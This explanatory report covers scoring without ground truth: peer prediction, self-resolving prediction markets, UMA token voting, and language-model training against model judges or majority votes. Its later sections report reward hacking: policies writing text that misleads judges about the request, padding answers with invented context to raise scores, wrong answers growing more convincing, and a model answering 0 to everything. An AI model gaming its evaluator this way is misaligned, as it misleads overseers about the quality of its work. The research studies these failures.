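Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that pays for honest reports and also combines them into a single forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and state a probability that the answer to a question is yes. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last trader's forecast then takes the place of the true answer, and each earlier trader receives

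payment = r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

where q is the trader's forecast, p is the forecast just before it, and r is the last one. A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last trader says 80%, and loses 0.17 if the last trader says 40%.

The final few traders receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after them. For an average of 20 traders who earn a score, plus five who receive the fee, the operator would close the market with a 4% probability after each forecast.

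Because the last trader sees the earlier forecasts, a trader who believes 70% might say 90% to pull the last forecast upward. Honesty survives if enough traders come afterwards, each with new information that is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that after k such traders, the last forecast that someone can expect differs from their own true belief by at most

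¼ × ((1 − η) ÷ η − η ÷ (1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the lowest probability of any piece of information under either answer. The term 1 − δ measures how similar the information would look under "yes" and "no," with 1 meaning identical. If each trader has a clue that is right 90% of the time, η is 0.1 and 1 − δ is 0.6, so 11 later traders are enough to keep the difference below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 70% of the time, the formula requires 45 later traders.

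Traders who all repeat the same forecast earn nothing, because no forecast improves on the one before. There could still be an equilibrium in which everyone reverses "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market with real traders, and they describe the evidence on related methods as limited and mixed.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is skeptical of a simpler version, in which an ordinary prediction market pays out on its own final price, and calls it "a bubble without a fundamental value." The review describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders based on the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so the market's accuracy doesn't show that a market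 works when traders know it will pay out on its own final price.

### A mistake that everyone shares

All three methods give people a reason to report what they believe, as long as others do the same and each person's information bears on the question and is sufficiently independent of the others'. They don't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

Suppose the manufacturer of a poor product sends reviewers specially checked units, and 95% of the reviewers have a good experience and honestly report "good." Ana bought her unit in a shop, found it defective, and knows about the special units. Under peer prediction, she can expect a payment of −0.62 for reporting "bad" and −0.39 for reporting "good." She therefore has an incentive to repeat the other reviewers' mistake, even though she is the only reviewer who knows the product is poor.

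The self-resolving market would have the same problem. If 45 later traders have all read the same misleading article, together they contribute roughly one clue, and the last trader could be very confident but wrong.

### Token holders decide what happened

Some blockchain systems use payment for agreement to settle contracts worth millions of dollars. Polymarket settles its Bitcoin contracts automatically but sends disputes over many of its other contracts to one such system, UMA. It still did so in the autumn of 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

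To settle a contract, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes what happens next. The proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals. Disputes can lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token, who submit their votes in secret and reveal them later. The vote takes two to four days, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

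Since the vote determines which answer is correct, a voter gains by matching the majority, as Ana gained by matching Ben. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which people try to pick the most popular contestant. The vote often works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to coordinate on.

Few proposals are disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) reports 27,378 proposals and 64 disputes in November 2025 for the group of contracts it examined. The first proposal matched the final settlement 99.9% of the time, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because a proposal that nobody disputes becomes the settlement even if it is wrong.

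Many disputes are also fairly harmless. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters decided the proposal had come too early. Another 25% ended in "yes," 19% in "no," and 2% in "unknown."

But a small number of disputes can involve a lot of money. Outlook Money, citing a Bloomberg analysis, reported that UMA's process settled 230 disputed Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Those 230 contracts had more than $1 billion in trading volume.

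### When voters have bets

A few holders can decide a UMA vote. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. An honest voter might be afraid to oppose a large holder who publicly backs the wrong answer. The survey's example is a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Trump before April 2025. It paid out on "yes," although the two governments didn't sign a deal until April 30.

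Secret voting doesn't help if voters announce their choices. Barron's (2026) described a contract about Trump and Xi whose price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote used the chat service Discord to announce a "yes" vote. Two other voters held bets on "no" and voted "no."

Barron's also randomly sampled 50 Polymarket contracts that UMA votes had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the contract, and their votes always matched their bets. The Wall Street Journal found a lower rate, with at least one voter having a financial stake in the outcome in about one dispute in five (reported in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts.

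The match between votes and bets doesn't prove that the bets changed the votes, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is "no" will bet on "no" and vote for it too. Comparing the votes of people with and without bets in the same dispute would give better evidence.

Peer prediction assumes that Ana gains nothing from her report except what the website pays, but a UMA voter can also have money in the contract being settled. A voter with $50,000 at stake might risk $2,000 in tokens to vote for a false answer. If that answer wins, the voters who told the truth lose tokens instead. UMA's defense is that buying enough tokens to control the vote should cost more than an attacker could gain. *SoK* warns that this protection could weaken over time, because successful attacks may lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper.

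Augur, an older system, has a different last resort. A large enough dispute splits its token into one version for each answer, and holders must choose one. Those who choose a false answer may hold tokens nobody wants, so they have to consider what people outside the vote will believe.

Some disputes are about what a contract means. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that traders disagreed in June 2026 over a $345 million contract on a peace deal with Iran. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and negotiators had reached an interim agreement. A voter with a bet could choose the more profitable reading without saying anything clearly false, just as a bank could choose a profitable answer from the range of honest LIBOR answers.

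### A small model that scores larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, scores each answer by how much it helps to predict another participant's answer:

score = ln(probability of the other answer, given this one) − ln(probability of the other answer alone)

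If reading one answer raises the expert's probability for another from 2% to 6%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 1%, the score is −0.7. The expert doesn't have to judge whether either answer is correct.

The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues had true labels but used them only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the first model on 120,000 pairs of answers to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

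This restored most of the accuracy that the model had lost, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. It had little effect on models that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the experiment is evidence that peer prediction can undo deception, but not that it can teach a model new facts. The pairs were also fixed before training began, so the model could not find new answers that exploited the score, unlike in the repeated training steps described earlier.

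In evaluation, peer prediction was better at spotting deception when the expert was much smaller than the participants. It still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size, while judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer makes its predictions worse than it would a stronger expert's.

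Qiu and colleagues also measured how closely the scores tracked correctness, which is different from spotting deception. The participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
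| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to receive lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. A developer with a capable, trustworthy judge would do better to use that judge directly. Even useful scores tend to correlate weakly with a simple right-or-wrong label, and the correlation rose to 0.50 when Qiu and colleagues compared averages by subject. But it varied widely between subjects, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

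The number of deceivers also matters. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more deceived, they scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four deceived, and results were mixed when three did. Even then, if only one participant switched from deception to honesty, its score generally rose. The theory covers this kind of individual change, but when one policy writes all the answers, each training step changes them all together.

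Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which violates the independence the theory requires. Qiu and colleagues repeated the deception tests with models from different families and found similar results, although different models can share errors too. Suppose three participants add 13 and 28, forget to carry the 1, and write 31. Each of their answers helps the expert predict the other two. A fourth participant that correctly writes 41 would score lower unless the expert could tell from a correct solution that the others would forget to carry.

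## Training experiments in which a model grades the answers

Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers. In most reinforcement learning, the model being trained keeps writing new answers for the judge to score, so it can find answers that score higher than they deserve. Several researchers have trained models this way on questions with known answers, using the known answers only to measure accuracy.

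### A model that marks its own sums

Zhou ran this experiment on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then graded them without a reference answer. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou ran two rounds of training and repeated the experiment three times.

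On 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards. The share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

A model of this size can do much better at school arithmetic. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for only a final answer and its working in a fixed format. This gave the judge many wrong answers to accept. When the model could reason first, it started with 76–88% of answers correct, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy ended at about 0.1 instead of 0.74.

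Much of that 0.74 gap also existed before training. The untrained model accepted 716 of every 1,000 of its own answers although only 209 were correct, a gap of 0.51, and training added the other 0.23.

The judge changed during training too, because it was the same model as the policy. To separate changes in the judge from changes in the answers, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after the first round. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The later wrong answers that passed were shorter on average.

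Zhou then repeated the training with an exact check in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts, not the training method, had made the gap grow. But the gap doesn't grow in every run. With Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, the pass rate jumped in three of five runs and changed little in the other two.

### Why a wrong answer passes

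A judge without a reference answer can solve the problem itself and compare the results, or it can read the working and look for anything that seems wrong. It doesn't have to solve the problem, and if it tries, its solution tends to follow the answer it is grading, because a language model bases each word on all the text before it, including that answer.

This is why Zhou says such a judge scores plausibility. In the question about the children's pictures, the policy set up the right sum but wrote 31 instead of 41. That solution is nearly identical to a correct one, so it is harder to reject than a wrong answer with confused working. As training makes rejected answers rarer, a growing share of the remaining wrong answers look right.

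### Three judges with similar blind spots

A developer could try to catch these errors with a different model. In Zhou's experiment, models from other families, which had played no part in the training, graded the same answers. The table shows how many wrong answers each accepted in the mildest of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
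| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: the small Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel averaged 65% across all three runs after training. If its members had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers in the mildest run (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). All three actually accepted 55%, barely less than Llama accepted alone, so a wrong answer that persuaded one judge usually persuaded the others too.

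Training on the panel's verdict didn't change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the larger Qwen model, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou remedied the problem by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

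| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | about 0.90 |
| Recomputes the answer and rejects if unsure, with the policy's answer in view | 0.719 |
| Writes its own answer first, with the policy's answer in view | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 0.010–0.012 |

The drop from 0.719 to 0.012 is therefore an improvement over a judge that was told to recompute, and that judge already did somewhat better than the ordinary one. The ordinary judge was also told to solve the problem independently, but this instruction had little effect until the judge had to commit to an answer.

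The 0.012 comes from a sample with about 90 wrong answers, so it represents roughly one mistake. The last row is firmer evidence because it covers all 1,319 questions. In that row, the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers.

When Zhou used the last method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat. Even the exact check had added only 3 points in such a short run.

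Part of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on.

The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested it on small programming tasks. Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write eight programs at a time and kept the two best as examples for the next batch, rather than training a policy. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. A second set of tests, not used for selection, measured whether the programs worked.

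One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution before grading, no programs did. On another task, reading written durations, the same change raised the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. In one of those runs, the programs ended up with exactly the same hidden-test score as that solution.

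A stronger model isn't always the better judge. In separate attempts at the interval task, Opus 4.8 succeeded once in three tries and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time. As an ordinary judge, Haiku gave high scores to only 4 failing programs out of 96. A developer can check a judge cheaply by having it solve a few tasks with known answers. Gozel's check took 12 attempts per judge and cost about 15 pence for Opus.

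### Does the bound say anything?

Zhou also states that the damage has a limit, because the gap between pass rate and accuracy is at most 1 minus accuracy. This follows from arithmetic alone, since no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. If 20% are correct, for example, the gap can't exceed 80 percentage points. The limit holds for any judge, even one that accepts answers at random, so no experiment could refute it.

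The formula behind it is more useful:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

For the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, the gap is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. How close the gap comes to its limit depends on the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, which has to be measured by experiment. After training, the gap was 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. In a test where the policy could reason first, the gap was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the policy mostly answered correctly, the judge was slightly too strict and the gap was −0.041.

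Zhou calculates the limit on the gap from accuracy before training, so the gap can exceed it if accuracy falls during training. The limit held in Zhou's runs, where accuracy barely moved, but not in all of Wang's. Wang's smaller policy started with 33% of answers correct, which puts the limit at 0.67. After 150 steps with the weakest Qwen judge, the judge accepted practically all the policy's answers, but only 9% were correct, a gap of about 0.91.

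Zhou's paper also gives a second, more informative bound. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts should be no higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge instructed to recompute accepted 72% of wrong answers, so it wasn't solving the problems independently.

### Better judges and longer runs

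Zhou's main experiment used the policy as its own judge. Wang used separate judges that didn't change during training, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. Average accuracy on new questions rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, while the judge's pass rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

To test whether the judges caused these results, Wang also trained both policies on the true answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so it had room for improvement that it missed when trained with a judge. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with true answers, so its failure to improve under a judge is weaker evidence against the judges. The falls in its accuracy are stronger evidence, because they didn't occur with true answers.

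Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end. Across model families, a judge's size did not reliably predict how many it would accept. With the smaller policy and three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers accepted rose 37% of the way from its starting level to 100% for the Qwen judge, 67% of the way for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

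*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge that was a weaker model than the policy. According to Wang's summary, the policy exploited the judge's errors faster when the judge was made even weaker.

The best result for a judge comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by FuturixAI. The judge had about 26 billion parameters and the policy had 1.7 billion. FuturixAI used about 1,000 labeled answers to adjust the judge's scores so that, for example, answers scored 0.8 would be correct about 80% of the time. After 100 training steps on competition mathematics, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% from training on the true answers. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge's average score never rose above the policy's true accuracy.

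FuturixAI had also trained its judge for general decision making, but that training may not have mattered much. A judge built on the same underlying model without it, but with the same adjustment of scores, reached 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges could be chance. It probably mattered more that a strong judge was grading problems that the policy could mostly solve. When FuturixAI trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge estimated an average probability of 28% that an answer was correct, but only 17% of answers were. Accuracy on the usual test set still rose, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the true answers.

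A hundred steps may also be too few to expose a problem. When the smaller policy trained against Wang's strongest judge, it took more than 100 steps for the judge to accept half of the wrong answers it had initially rejected, and most runs never reached that point.

A judge's error rate only roughly predicts the effect of training on its judgments. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that it matters more whether the policy can learn to trigger an error. In one of those studies, flipping the reward on a random 40% of the questions, which the policy had no way to trigger, lowered a model's final accuracy only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python," which the policy could learn to write, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 86%. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the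 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Giving the judge the answer

An alternative is to give the judge a correct answer to compare with. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by comparing model judges' verdicts with those of experts on 1,200 model responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when it had to pick the correct one of two responses. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

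| Reference answer in front of the judge | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The expert's answer helped GPT-4o most on problems it couldn't solve itself. GPT-4o's own answer made it a worse judge of those problems, much as Opus's faulty program did in Gozel's experiment.

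The reference has to be correct. In another comparison, agreement across five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when the reference contained a deliberate mistake. It was 0.69 with experts' answers and 0.61 with answers that GPT-4o wrote and people checked, so developers can get much of the benefit by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. The check is necessary because model-written answers can be unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 model-written reference answers in a widely used test set were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

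This study didn't train a policy, so nothing pushed the responses towards the judge's weak points. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes what can happen when training does push them that way. Su was comparing 16 training runs for another project. In one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

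The model hadn't learned the facts. Su checked 150 of its SimpleQA answers at the end of training, and only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. GPT-4o had passed 31.3% of the 150 answers, and the post doesn't explain why this is so far below the 95% on its training chart. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o passed contained the reference answer. The post's summary gives 6.7% for this group, but its table shows that the figure applies to all 150 answers.

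The model had started writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. When Su had GPT-4o add this kind of layout to the untrained model's answers, their judged accuracy rose from 5% to 17%. That suggests the layout raised the scores, unless GPT-4o also corrected some answers. Grading the trained model's answers five times gave nearly the same result each time, so averaging the scores wouldn't have helped.

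Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether two answers meant the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. But 15 of the first 16 runs didn't have the problem either, so the new instructions may not fully explain its absence.

### When the reference is another model

When the task is arithmetic, researchers can check every answer and repeat the training with rewards based on the true answers. This lets them show which way a judge pushes the policy and why. They can't do this for essays, and the numbers measured on arithmetic don't apply to essays either, because they depend on how often the policy is wrong and how easily its errors pass for correct work.

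Researchers who study open-ended tasks often use a stronger model's judgments in place of ground truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as this reference judge. It scored replies to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the reference judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

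Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the highest possible score from the judge used to train them. When that judge didn't reason, the scores from the reference judge eventually fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found in 2022 that training against a learned reward model likewise first raised and then lowered the score from a reference model.

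With the judges that reasoned, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the replies of one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was instead writing text that misled the judge about the request and the quality of its reply. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public test set, where the policy outscored Gemini 2.5 at creative writing.

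The reference judge is also a model, and the policy had found a weakness that the reference judge shared with the smaller judges. The smaller judges may have learned the weakness by training on the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the reference judge's scores fell again, as they had with the judges that didn't reason.

Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of replies didn't predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with it slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but only the smaller judge produced policies that the reference judge continued to rate highly.

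*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply, and compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger reference model. It considers only whether the gap between the scores widens during training, not its size, because a constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap. But a bias towards long replies can widen it if the replies get longer. And if both judges share a weakness, as in Liu and colleagues' study, their scores can rise together while the replies get worse.

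The rubric can also introduce errors. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that reasonable-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in the intended domain by up to 27.9% without affecting its results on standard tests. Policies trained on the judge's labels picked up the resulting bias.

Liu and colleagues were able to discover their problem by reading the replies because a reply that ignores the request is easy to spot. Only an expert would notice subtly wrong medical advice, and experts disagree with one another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models as its reference for medical and scientific replies. Each model agrees with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with one another, so when the panel and the training judge differ, a human grader may not be able to settle which is right.

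## Training experiments in which the majority answer is the reward

Training on a majority-vote reward sometimes raises accuracy on mathematics problems almost as much as training on true labels. In other runs, accuracy rises and then collapses while the reward stays near its maximum. The outcome seems to depend more on whether wrong majorities on different questions push the model in the same direction than on how often the majority is wrong.

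### Gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on the same questions they used to test it, but without the answers. One set was MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. Wilson and colleagues report that the most frequent of the model's 64 answers to each problem was correct on 66.4% of these problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, a single answer was also correct more often, on average, than the most frequent answer had been before training. This is surprising, because a model that only learned to always give its original most frequent answer could score no higher than 66.4%.

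Wilson and colleagues also collected results from studies that trained the same model both ways. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved in experiments by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025). The figures are approximate because Wilson and colleagues read them off a chart.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
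| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 43 | 78.5 | 78 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 52 | 71 | 86.5 |

Training on majority votes worked nearly as well as training on true labels for the Llama and DeepSeek models, but true labels added only about 6 and 4.5 points, so the results had little room to differ. True labels improved the two Qwen models much more. One of them gained as much from majority votes as from true labels, and the other gained a little over half as much.

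Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) also found that training on majority votes and training on true labels gave similar results, in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that initially solved 63.6% of MATH-500 reached 67.8% when trained on majority votes and 66.8–67.6% when trained on true labels by four different methods.

Majority voting falls further behind on harder questions. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three sets of competition problems. The sets include AMC and AIME 2024, which come from American contests, and AIME is the hardest of the three.

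| Test set | Before training | Majority vote | True labels | Share of the true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 67% |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 | 26% |

This is probably because the vote is wrong more often on hard problems. But the comparison puts majority voting at a disadvantage, because this study also trained on the test questions. A model trained on true labels can learn the answers to the 30 AIME questions, so Yang and colleagues treat its scores as an upper bound.

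The experiments also measured agreement, the share of the model's answers to a question that match the most frequent one. Agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under true labels. It reached its ceiling at around step 125, and accuracy stopped improving soon after.

### A model that answers zero

Accuracy can also fall. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites Shafayat and colleagues' finding that long training on majority-answer rewards can end in collapse, and reports several collapses in its own experiments. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 1,024 science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

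By step 846 the model was giving the same final answer, 0, to every question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain concentration with 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out that it would take 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its samples agreed, so every one earned the full reward.

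Zhang and colleagues had warned of this ten months earlier, pointing out that a model could get the majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Training can do almost nothing to reverse this state. When every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so only the small drift penalty can still change the model.

Most of the other models that Rahman and colleagues tested also failed under majority voting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model became worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Only a Qwen model specialized in mathematics improved, in both mathematics and science. Rewarding models for their own confidence was even worse and led to collapse in every setting.

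A model's earlier training can affect whether majority-vote training helps. Rahman and colleagues trained the base Llama model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 solutions with the reasoning written out. Majority-vote training then improved the model, but it didn't help when they left the reasoning out of the solutions.

### Why the favorite answer wins

Zhang and colleagues state the basic argument against majority voting as a theorem. If training keeps rewarding the answer that a model gives most often to a question, the probability that the model gives that answer approaches 1, whether or not the answer is right.

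The correct answer to the earlier sum is 41. Suppose the model answers 31 with probability 45%, 41 with probability 40% and 28 with probability 15%. With enough samples, 31 wins the vote. Suppose also that each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer against each other answer by 1.5.

| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 45% | 55.1% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
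| 41 (correct) | 40% | 32.7% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| 28 | 15% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

If 41 had started at 45% and 31 at 40%, the percentages would be the same, but 41 would rise towards 100% instead of 31. Training on true labels also drives one answer towards 100%, but always the correct one.

This argument is about each question by itself, and it implies that single answers can become as accurate as the original vote but no more so. That doesn't fit what Zuo and colleagues found, so training on one question must also be changing the answers to others.

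### How other questions correct a wrong label

Wilson and colleagues tried to explain this by studying whole batches of questions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice from the same starting point, once on majority votes and once on true labels. Both runs used the same 256 mathematics questions at each step, with 16 answers to each.

Each of the 256 questions in a batch contributes an update to the model's parameters, and the training program applies the sum of these updates. Because all questions share the same parameters, one question's update also changes the model's answers to the others. In a smaller Qwen model, a small step in the direction of another question's update changed a question's output more than half as much as a step in the direction of its own. The other 255 questions in the batch together have a far larger effect on a question's output than its own update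 does.

Wilson and colleagues calculated that the first majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. Each question's own wrong label made little difference, and the other questions in the batch pushed the model towards the correct answer about as strongly as they would have under true labels.

The improvement carried over to problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, or about 20%. Resampling from the same model would correct only about 7% of wrong majority answers by chance. Of the 68 problems with a correct majority answer before training, 3 had a wrong one afterward.

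### A weaker step and a wrong direction

To compare the two kinds of training, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × true-label update + misdirection

The first part points the same way as the true-label update. If β is 0.4, the model moves only 60% as far in that direction, which is much like training with smaller steps. The misdirection is at right angles to the true-label update, so it turns the model off course. If R is the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the true-label update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

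cosine = (1 − β) ÷ √((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

At step 20, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24. This means the majority-vote update moved the model 98% as far as the true-label update in the correct direction, but also moved it sideways by 24% of that update's length. The two updates were therefore 14 degrees apart, down from about 22 degrees at the start of training.

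The size of the misdirection depends on how the errors add up:

R² = ε × (s_e² ÷ s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The typical length of an error is s_e, and the typical length of a question's true-label arrow is s_g. The term ρ_e measures how closely the errors align with one another, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-label arrows. A value of 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they all point the same way.

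The table shows R when 30% of majorities are wrong, errors are as long as true-label arrows, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. It covers unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) and errors that align as closely as the true-label arrows do (ρ_e = 0.02).

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
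| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

In a batch of 256 questions, about 77 have a wrong majority answer. If the errors are unrelated, they add up like steps in random directions, and 77 such steps of length 1 typically end about √77, or 8.8, from where they began. The 256 true-label updates add up to a length of about 40 because they share a small component that accumulates with every question. The total error is therefore about 0.22 times the length of the true-label update. A batch four times as large doubles the total error but nearly quadruples the true-label update.

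Shared errors also accumulate with every question, so a larger batch can't reduce R below 0.30 in this example. R could fall below that only if fewer majorities were wrong or their errors had less in common.

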